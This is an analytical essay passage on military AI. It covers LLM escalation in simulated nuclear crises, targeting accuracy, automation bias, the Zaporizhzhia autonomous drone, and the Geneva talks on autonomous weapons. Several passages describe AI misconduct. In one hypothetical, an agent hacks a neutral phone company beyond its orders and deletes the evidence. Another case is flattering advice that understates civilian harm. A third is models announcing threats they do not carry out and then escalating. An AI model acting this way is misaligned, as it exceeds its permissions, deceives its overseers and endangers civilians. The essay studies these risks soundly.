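### Deadlines and differences between models

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory won.

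GPT-5.2's play changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model, but with a deadline it reached that level in every game and won 75%. In one game, it mostly held back for 18 turns, once announcing a nuclear threat but carrying out only a conventional attack. On turn 19, with the deadline one turn away, it chose tactical strikes, which the accident rule turned into strategic war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through.

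Claude behaved much the same with or without a deadline. It usually escalated as far as threatening cities and never went further. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels it usually did more than it had announced. Gemini was harder to predict, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time.

The deadline games also differed in other ways, so the clock may not explain the whole change. In one scenario, the player was told that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that defeat meant the end of its government and that it had to consider all options. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The best evidence for a deadline effect is the competition over mineral deposits, in which GPT-5.2 still reached the tactical level both times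 even though national survival was not at stake. Running each scenario with and without a clock would be a cleaner test.

The scoring also encouraged escalation. A side that chose the lower rung lost ground, so conceding nearly always brought it closer to defeat, which may be why no model made a concession. In a real crisis, a leader who gives up some territory may save millions of lives, but the scoring did not reflect that. But the rules cannot explain why the models differed, since all three played by the same ones. When Claude received the warning of a first strike, it doubted the intelligence, began by returning to pre-crisis positions and eventually won.

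### What the games can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat contests between models as war games. Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, both use war games in their research. They argue that a war game is a way to study human judgement under pressure, including the experience and fears that players bring, so replacing the players with models produces data about models. They consider Payne's study careful, but think it provides little evidence of how a crisis between human leaders would unfold.

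Panda and Reddie also find the escalation unsurprising, given what the models were trained on. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat to avoid one. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models learn from it.

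Their first point is right, but it matters less for a model that gives advice. Anyone deciding whether a chatbot should draft options for a president wants to know how the chatbot behaves, whether or not Kennedy would have behaved the same way. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that no one is "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already shape human strategists' discussions.

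The explanation from training texts is plausible but untested. Payne thinks RLHF may have given GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which a looming defeat could overcome. This is nearly the opposite of the view Panda and Reddie also attribute to him, that RLHF makes models prone to escalate. His hypothesis fits the 2024 result better, since the model without RLHF was the most escalatory, although five models are too few to settle the matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that nobody yet knows the cause. In their war game with AI players, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war for several turns, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. This surprised League and Dawson, who had read Rivera and Payne, so they raised the stakes and gave one side tactical nuclear weapons.

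More realistic scenarios also produced less dramatic results in Leo Keay's simulations of a war over Taiwan, described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it was usually limited. Keay reports that his exercises with human players had similar results, but he had given the model insights from human exercises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

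### A larger test with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with newer models than the three he tested. The closest follow-up is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini, 76 written crises and asked them to choose one of five actions in each, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. They asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options.

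Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by about four percentage points, a much smaller change than Payne saw with deadlines.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's 95% is for whole games, and the two sides together made about 31 choices per game on average. His data include 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides' last choices in every game were also at that level, the total would be 70 out of about 650. The rate per choice was therefore between 4% and 11%, and some of those choices were threats. The remaining difference probably has more to do with the format,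 since Jensen and colleagues' models answered single questions and had no opponent.

A small risk per answer can add up over a long crisis. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. A model with a 1.9% chance of recommending nuclear use on each of 31 independent occasions would have about a 45% chance of recommending it at least once. This is only an illustration, because a real adviser's answers would depend on one another.

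### Overconfident people

The effect of such advice also depends on the people who receive it. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the two 2024 studies, says that war games with AI players have shown the models to be fragile and prone to hallucination over many turns. But she thinks the greater danger is people's tendency to overestimate new technology.

Schneider's evidence comes from an earlier war game about cyber weapons. Players on the brink of nuclear war, with no good way out, received a tool for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. The instructions said that its effects were uncertain. Players ignored the uncertainty because they wanted a way out, and those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the tool and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. She expects inexperienced missile crews and new presidents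 to make similar mistakes with AI and recommends training them to question it.

The comparison is only suggestive, because an uncertain weapon differs from uncertain advice. But her players were in much the same position as GPT-5.2 near its deadline, close to defeat with no easy escape. If both findings hold outside the laboratory, a model would be most likely to recommend a nuclear strike just when its user most wanted to believe that a strike would work. GPT-5.2 described its last move in the game with Gemini as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

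### Erratic or badly disposed

Misidentifying a building is an error, but a recommendation to escalate may not be. In Pfaff's terms, how to respond to an adversary is a mystery, meaning a question with no correct answer to score against. Critics who cite these simulations therefore need to say what is wrong with the models. A model could give different answers to the same question, or it could reliably give dangerous advice.

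Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Gemini was the most consistent, but also the most likely to choose nuclear use. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A lower setting would probably make the answers more uniform, but would not improve their quality.

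Payne's results mostly concern the models' dispositions. Claude escalated to threats against cities regularly enough for an opponent to plan around it, and GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour consistently when it had a deadline. Random error would not produce these patterns, so the study supports a worry about the models' judgement more than the usual complaint that AI is erratic. The models may also have been playing their assigned roles, since one of the two leaders was supposed to be a risk-taker. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style.

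Staff could expose an erratic adviser by asking the same question several times, but an adviser that reliably gave bad advice would pass that check, and its consistency might even make it more persuasive. Commanders who knew about a steady bias could allow for it, as they do with a hawkish general. GPT-5.2's aggression, however, appeared only under certain conditions. It would have seemed cautious in a test without deadlines and to officers who had used it through months of calm. Gemini lost after basing its decisions on that record of caution.

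Testers would therefore need to repeat the question, vary the time limit and the stakes, and compare the models with people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players, so their studies can't show whether a model that threatens nuclear attack in a fifth of its answers is more hawkish than a group of generals given the same crises. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer their scenarios next.

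## Whether more accurate AI would answer the objection

Many of the accuracy figures that critics cite describe old software. Maven's 60% comes from tests that became public in 2024, and Lavender's reported 90% from a check early in the war in Gaza. Defenders can accept both figures and still reject the critics' conclusion, because AI is improving quickly and the people it would help or replace also make mistakes. If the objection is only about errors, an accurate enough system would answer it.

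### Tired analysts and improving models

The army analysts who outperformed Maven in those tests still got 16% of objects wrong. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports a laboratory target-recognition task in which people working without an automated aid averaged 70% correct in their first set of trials and 84% in a second. These rates depend on how hard the researchers made the task, so they don't show how often people err in war. But an analyst at the end of a night shift would probably do worse than a rested volunteer, and a fair test would compare the software with that analyst.

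The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, notes that supporters of decision-support systems also expect them to reduce the risk to civilians. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* objects that such claims are hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza, but those reports cannot show how a much better system would perform.

Laboratory evidence suggests that software quality matters a great deal. In the target-recognition task, people with imperfect aids were right 81% and 82% of the time, no better than practised people working alone. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes another experiment, in which a highly reliable aid made people more accurate on a difficult task than they were with a less reliable aid or none. The less reliable aid made no significant difference. This favours the defenders, since analysts most need help with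 difficult cases.

General-purpose models are also improving fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software task they could complete was doubling about every four months. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That autumn METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. These findings don't measure targeting, but they make a test score from 2024 a poor guide to what an army could buy now.

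### Success at a task and dependable success

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then calculate the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. METR cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything longer. The model's 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Requiring 80% success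 instead of 50% shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five.

The length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, called the 80% horizon, is also increasing. On 20 April the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert in the Institute's survey expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview nearly reached that within weeks. But an 80% success rate means one failure in five, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

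Software time horizons don't directly measure how well AI identifies targets, which may take a person only seconds. Identification is usually hard because the evidence is poor, not because the work is long. METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found in earlier research that models did worse on messier work.

Progress seems to be slower where nobody can easily check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Developers have made rapid gains in coding and mathematics by training models on answers that a computer can check. This method is harder to use when confirmation comes late, and in targeting confirmation may never come, because an army often does not find out whether the man it killed was a fighter.

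In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related criticism of forecasts based on METR's chart. He argues that OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026 show the 80% horizon on real work growing far more slowly than the forecasts implied. But staff may give newer models messier work, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Accuracy is also only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues assessed 15 models on whether they gave the same result each time, whether they still worked when conditions changed, whether their stated confidence matched how often they succeeded, and how much damage their failures caused. They found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. The study tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software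 tools, so its results may not hold for image recognition or for newer models.

Well-judged confidence can matter more than accuracy. For example, suppose analysts have time to study 150 of 1,000 names and catch every error in the files they study.

- One model gets 100 names wrong but marks 150 as doubtful, including 90 of the errors. Ten errors remain.
- A second model gets only 50 wrong but gives no sign of which ones. Analysts who choose 150 files at random catch seven or eight, and more than 40 errors remain.

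The less accurate model leads to fewer wrongful strikes.

### Supervisors of a system that is nearly always right

Better software can make its supervisors less watchful. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automated aids. Kahn and colleagues cite the review's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely, which goes a little beyond the finding because it compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy.

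Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. They found the bias mostly in diagnostic tasks where the advice was hard to verify. An officer reading a Lavender score has a similar difficulty verifying it.

Radiologists are a useful comparison because they are experts who make serious judgements from images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. All the radiologists saw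 ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show that this caused their trust in the later ones.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that both novices and experts become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

Even so, over-reliance need not cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch half of its mistakes, so 5% of its proposals are errors that get through. If an improved system is wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers trust it so much that they catch only a tenth of its mistakes, that rate falls to 0.9%. Even if they caught none, it would be only 1%, so the rate could rise only if reviewers had caught more than 90% of the first system's mistakes. A careful unit might have managed that, but officers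 with 20 seconds for each name almost certainly did not.

### Enemies who adapt

The calculation assumes that the improved system stays accurate, but an enemy will try to prevent that. Fighters can change their habits, build decoys or copy the appearance of civilians. Maven's early models struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, even though that damage was not meant to deceive them. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so a good score on their measures would not show that a system could withstand deception.

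A more accurate classifier may not help if the evidence it uses no longer distinguishes fighters from civilians. If fighters stop using military trucks and drive the same white vans as everyone else, labeling every van correctly would not show who is inside. The software would need other evidence, such as where the van had come from, and the enemy could adapt to that too.

Human analysts also fall for decoys, and an army may be able to retrain one model faster than it can retrain thousands of people. But until the model is retrained, every unit using it may make the same mistake. Developers need reliable examples of the enemy's new behaviour to retrain it, and these are scarce when nobody investigates past strikes properly.

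Adaptation is most dangerous when supervisors have grown used to a system that works. If the improved system's error rate rose suddenly from 1% to 20%, and reviewers still caught only a tenth of its mistakes, 18% of its proposals would be undetected errors. That is more than three times the rate for the older, less accurate system, whose reviewers were more sceptical. An army could reduce this danger by continually checking a random sample of recent proposals, since a test from before the war would not reveal the change.

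### More targets with fewer errors each

A system with a lower error rate can still make far more mistakes if it produces many more targets. The example below takes its volumes from Aviv Kochavi's comparison of 50 targets a year with 100 a day. The error rates are invented, and the second column assumes that the army keeps up the wartime pace for a whole year, which it might not.

| | 50 targets a year | 100 targets a day |
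|---|---|---|
| Assumed error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Targets in a year | 50 | 36,500 |
| Wrong targets | 2.5 | 365 |
| Correct targets | 47.5 | 36,135 |

The error rate falls to a fifth, but the faster system produces 730 times as many targets, so the number of wrong targets rises 146-fold, from 2.5 to 365. To keep that number at 2.5, the system could make only one mistake in 14,600 targets. According to CIGI, faster targeting lets mistakes spread faster.

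However, correct identifications rise even more, from 47.5 to 36,135. A defender can argue that destroying so many real military targets might shorten the war and save lives on both sides, while a critic can reply that attacks on correct targets also kill bystanders. Which of them is right depends on what the extra attacks achieve and whom they kill, and neither the error rate nor the number of errors measures that.

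The objection also assumes that more proposed targets lead to more attacks. Other factors, such as aircraft, bombs or a commander's orders, may limit the number of attacks, as seems to have happened in the war with Iran. In that case, better software replaces some of the wrong targets with right ones. Where the supply of targets is the limit, as Israeli sources said it had been in earlier Gaza wars, an army would need to cap its attacks to keep the number of errors down.

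### Lawful targets and the loss of restraint

Shereshevsky and Shany argue that software weakens a practical limit on how much armies attack, which would be true even if every target were correct. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If an attack on each target killed one civilian on average and was always proportionate, the human-led process would lead to 100 civilian deaths and the AI system to 18,250, with no misidentifications or unlawful attacks. Shereshevsky worries most about wars between bitter enemies, because hatred also weakens the moral and practical reasons for holding back.

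He describes this as a theoretical argument without data. The effect might not always be so large, because an army able to carry out only 100 attacks could use the longer list to choose the 100 that endanger the fewest civilians. The best test would compare how many lawful targets an army left alone before and after it adopted such a system, with the same rules of engagement and a similar enemy, but armies rarely publish lists of what they chose not to attack.

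### Which objections depend on accuracy

| Objection | Whether better AI would remove it |
|---|---|
| The software misidentifies too many people and objects | Yes, if tests in current conditions confirm the improvement |
| Supervisors trust it too much | Partly, because fewer errors reach them but they may catch a smaller share |
| Enemies adapt to it | Partly, if the army can detect the change and retrain the model quickly |
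| More attacks produce more errors in total | Only if accuracy improves faster than the number of attacks grows |
| A larger supply of lawful targets erodes restraint | No, and better AI could make this worse |

Misidentification is the objection that armies can test most directly. If investigators checked about 300 randomly chosen identifications against good independent evidence and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than 1%. They would have to repeat the check as the war changed. Critics who object only to misidentification should say what result would change their minds. Anthropic did not do this when it refused to let the Pentagon use its current models in autonomous weapons.

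In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky take concerns about the accuracy of autonomous weapons seriously, but note that critics who rely on these concerns cannot rule out a future AI that complies with the law. Their own objection applies even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do.

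## How the argument differs from objections to autonomy and fears of losing control

Critics of military AI often make several arguments at once, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. The Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots campaign object to machines deciding to kill people, even when the machines choose correctly. Some AI developers fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. More accurate software would answer much of the unreliability argument, but it would not answer the campaigners' objection and could increase the developers' fears.

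| | Unreliability | Autonomy | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The system makes grave errors that people will not catch and cannot undo | A machine decides to kill someone, even if it picks the right person | A capable system pursues aims that its operators did not set |
| Systems at issue | Any system that makes or informs a grave decision, including software that only advises | Weapons that select and attack targets themselves | Highly capable systems, military or civilian |
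| What would refute it | Realistic tests in which fewer errors get through than when people work alone | A convincing moral case that a person need not make the decision | Evidence that people can still stop and correct systems as they become more capable |
| Remedy | Testing, limits on use, or withdrawal | A ban on some weapons and restrictions on others | Limits on what a system can reach, outside monitoring, slower development |

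### Machines that decide to kill

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The objection to unpredictable weapons overlaps with the unreliability argument, because better engineering could make a weapon more predictable. The objection to weapons that target people is separate, because the ban would cover even a weapon that recognised every enemy soldier correctly. A Patriot battery firing automatically at ballistic missiles would presumably be restricted rather than banned.

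Rights groups say that autonomous weapons leave robots to interpret international law. An opinion piece in Formosa Deportiva adds a political objection. During the 2011 uprising in Egypt, the army refused to fire on protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak fell. The writer thinks Mubarak might have stayed in power with weapons that did not depend on soldiers' willingness to fire. This objection does not depend on the weapons making errors, since a dictator would get more use out of an accurate weapon than an inaccurate one.

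Defenders reply that artillery crews do not choose who dies either. Some experts think the law should one day require weapons to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. The comparison with artillery is fair when a drone searches one trench for five minutes, since its operator knows roughly what is there, but it is much weaker when a drone searches a city for a day.

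Some objections to autonomous weapons rest on claims about accuracy. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in the same place, so he authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that AI that flagged contradictions between those sources might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. He argues that software cannot judge intentions in close combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing or planting a bomb. A trial could in principle prove him wrong, and he concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

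Ramos also recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. That part of his argument would hold however well a machine performed in trials, because a machine cannot take responsibility for its mistakes. Its commander still could, but for launching the machine rather than for choosing the target.

### Systems with aims of their own

Fears of losing control come mainly from people who build or study the most capable AI. Moffett (2026) recounts in *Faster, not wiser* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then called for slower development, independent monitoring and better global regulation.

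People who hold this view worry about competent models. A model that cannot plan may still give bad advice, but it is unlikely to escape the control of the people in charge. An army that bought a more capable model to reduce targeting errors might therefore increase the danger that worries Coxon.

People also use "losing control" more loosely. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told the Daily Telegraph that "humanity is losing control" of AI in warfare, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. He was talking about what happens when armies combine AI with robots. An arms race to do this could become uncontrollable even if every drone followed its operator's commands.

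### Three examples

Suppose a drone searches a stretch of front line, is programmed to attack only enemy soldiers, and makes fewer mistakes than human pilots. Someone who objects only to errors would have to accept it, provided tests kept confirming the result as the enemy adapted. Amodei came close to this position when he publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The Red Cross would still want to ban the drone because it targets people. Someone who fears loss of control would have little further reason to object, because a narrow program for recognising soldiers has almost no scope to pursue other aims.

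Ukraine may already have tested something similar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light*, a man named Kokhanovskyy says of what appears to be the same test that "everything it sees will be killed". Such a weapon is accurate only where everyone present is a lawful target. In a village, it would kill civilians even if its software had no faults.

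In the second example, a decision-support system often recommends the wrong target, and an officer approves each strike. The unreliability argument is strongest here. On a narrow reading, the autonomy argument does not apply, because a person makes the decision. Many campaigners read it more broadly and ask whether the officer's control is meaningful. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" when she described the technology already on the battlefield.

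Loss of control seems remote in this case, but bad advice may not be random. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model might tell operators what they want to hear, for instance by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would impede a mission. Two advisers might each give 100 casualty estimates and get 20 wrong, one with ten too low and ten too high, the other with 19 too low and one too high. Their error rates are the same, but a commander working under a limit on civilian deaths would approve far more unlawful strikes with the second adviser. A tester would have to record whether each wrong estimate was too high or too low, and check whether mistakes became more frequent when the operator plainly wanted to attack.

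Suppose an army gives an AI agent access to its networks and tells it to find out where an enemy brigade is moving. The agent finds the correct answer by breaking into a phone company in a neutral country, then deletes the record of the break-in. It would pass a test of accuracy. One could call the break-in an error, because the agent did not do as it was told, but ordinary errors do not involve a cover-up. The autonomy argument does not apply here, since no machine decided to kill anyone.

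An officer's approval also serves a different purpose in this case. With the error-prone adviser, the officer has to notice a mistake, whereas approval of the agent's actions mainly requires that it cannot act until someone lets it, which depends more on passwords and network connections than on the officer's judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have seen AI models pursue unintended goals in experiments and that the same failures could plausibly affect military decision support. Models that escalated in simulated nuclear crises fall between the two cases, because they consistently gave dangerous advice but did nothing their instructions forbade.

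### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had sent the drone to the station but left it to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks.

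The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports their findings that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none in the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators said an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer contained terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had learned to attack. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were.

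The missing antenna alone is weak evidence of autonomy, since an older drone can follow a fixed route without one. But Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a longer Romanian version of the Times report, points out that a drone of that type would not need the Nvidia chip. The evidence that the drone was autonomous is therefore good, though it depends on the officials' account of the code.

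Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Moffett calls it the first reported use of killer robots against civilians by anyone, a broader claim than Bondar's.

The deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation error, as nothing suggests that the software mistook anyone for a target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Better navigation would have taken it to the petrol station, where an explosion among propane tanks could have killed nobody or many more people. Local air-defence officials said Russia was aiming at both civilian objects and military recruitment centres in these tests. Whoever chose the petrol station bears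 much of the blame, and a more reliable drone would have carried out that choice more effectively.

It is also unclear how much the drone's autonomy contributed. A pilot watching live video might have flown over the building or broken off the attack on seeing people run. But drones that follow programmed coordinates have no pilot either, and they can also hit buildings. This drone was an autonomous weapon because it chose which tank to attack, and that choice may have had no bearing on the crash.

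The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people might not have covered the drone, because it was looking for tanks. Its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might have, depending on how a treaty defined "unpredictable". Loss of control is a poor description of what happened, because the drone was carrying out the task its operators had given it, though badly. Moffett writes that the drones were completely beyond their operators' control, which is true in that nobody could call them back, but the Russian military built them that way.

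Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since tried to exploit the software's brittleness by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This may save the tanks, but a drone with no operator could still come down elsewhere in the city if its image recognition fails.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is closer to the autonomy argument than to the unreliability argument. Its January 2023 version requires commanders and operators to use an appropriate level of human judgement with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but bans neither. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that decision-support software, which the directive does not cover, has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that it preserves human judgement.

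The directive applies to a program that picks a building and passes the coordinates directly to a drone that attacks it, but not to a program that shows the building to an officer, who clicks to approve it after a glance. This distinction is odd because the program may have chosen the same building for the same reasons in both cases. An army that produced 1,000 targets a day could move its program outside the directive by having an officer spend 20 seconds on each target, which would take about five and a half hours.

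Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one named person is accountable for each attack involving AI-generated targets, and operators carefully review every such target at each stage. The military would also keep readable records of the system's reasoning and review the software legally, as it would a weapon. These demands are reasonable, although "carefully" would need a definition. If it meant ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 14 officers one 12-hour shift at each stage. A large military could staff that, so staffing alone would not be a good reason to refuse.

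Good records would also help with the other two concerns. Investigators could use them to spot an agent that had exceeded its instructions or to find out whether an officer had really made a decision.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. A group of government experts met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish a report that could become the basis for a new agreement. The Washington Post later described how American and Russian diplomats changed the text, and several outlets have relayed its account.

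According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, the two delegations had three things removed:

- a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a clause on taking ethical considerations into account
- a provision requiring a person to check certain military targets identified by AI before a strike.

The deletions affect the unreliability argument because the words "predictable" and "reliable" concern errors, and they affect the autonomy argument because the ethics clause accommodated people who object to machines killing at all. The provision on checking targets matters most for decision support, because it could have covered the software that proposes what to attack as well as the weapon.

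Accounts differ on whether that provision was deleted or weakened. Fakti.bg reports that the diplomats deleted it, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they forced its removal, but the opinion piece in Formosa Deportiva describes it as weakened. If it was only weakened, some duty to review targets may survive in the report. The same piece criticizes the text for covering only war, which would leave out a government's use of such weapons on its own citizens.

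Neither government has publicly explained its reasons. According to Report's *WP* (2026), the talks took place with the UN's cameras off and without observers from campaign groups, and the US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions. One could reasonably object to a broad duty of review because a crew defending a ship against missiles may have only seconds, but the provision already covered only certain targets. It is hard to think of a similar objection to the word "reliable".

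The report was not binding. The larger decision came at the convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 November, where most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, reports that by 3:30 in the morning on the final night, Russian objections had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

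On 21 November the states agreed to spend two years developing "an instrument" but left open whether it would be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents of binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier.

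### Which concern deserves priority

Moffett sees the three concerns as parts of one problem. He moves from the Zaporizhzhia drone to the warnings by Coxon and Amodei and then to Lavender and Maven, and concludes that neither companies nor states can regulate themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also put error and misaligned goals in one list of ways decision support can fail. Groups with these different concerns have also allied in Geneva. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, criticised the November agreement alongside Stop Killer Robots.

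AI can be both too unreliable to trust and capable enough to escape control. For example, a model may mistranslate an Arabic word and still be very good at breaking into computers. But the remedies can conflict, since an army that buys a more capable model to reduce errors may also make it harder to control. Adding an officer to approve each strike may satisfy a treaty on autonomous weapons without catching any more mistakes.

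Others think that talk of runaway AI distracts from harm that is already happening. The Formosa Deportiva piece argues that warnings from technology leaders make people imagine AI agents running amok, while AI in weapons gets less attention. The AI Now Institute's researchers made a related complaint about the attention given to chatbots and chemical or biological weapons. Their point about attention is plausible, but it doesn't show that one concern has displaced the other. The September talks suggest an obstacle other than distraction. According to the Post, the safeguard on checking AI-identified targets disappeared because two powerful governments, with about ten lawyers each, opposed it.

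A third group thinks that the focus on killer robots has drawn attention away from decision support, and its evidence is better. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, and the Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons. The Formosa Deportiva piece argues that in Gaza AI "has already taken over" targeting decisions and that officers do little more than rubber-stamp them. That overstates the machine's role, since commanders decided a great deal about thresholds and civilian deaths, but the underlying complaint is sound. Moffett writes that AI used in strike decisions has proved deadlier for civilians than killer robots have. The one documented killer robot attack in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, whereas the strike on the school in Minab killed more than 150. The comparison is rough because AI was at most one of several causes at Minab.

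Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can reasonably reply that it is easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it, and large militaries already fight with decision support. A treaty that also covered intelligence software would be harder to define and verify, and would give reluctant states more to object to. The number of deaths so far is therefore a poor guide to where a treaty could do most good.

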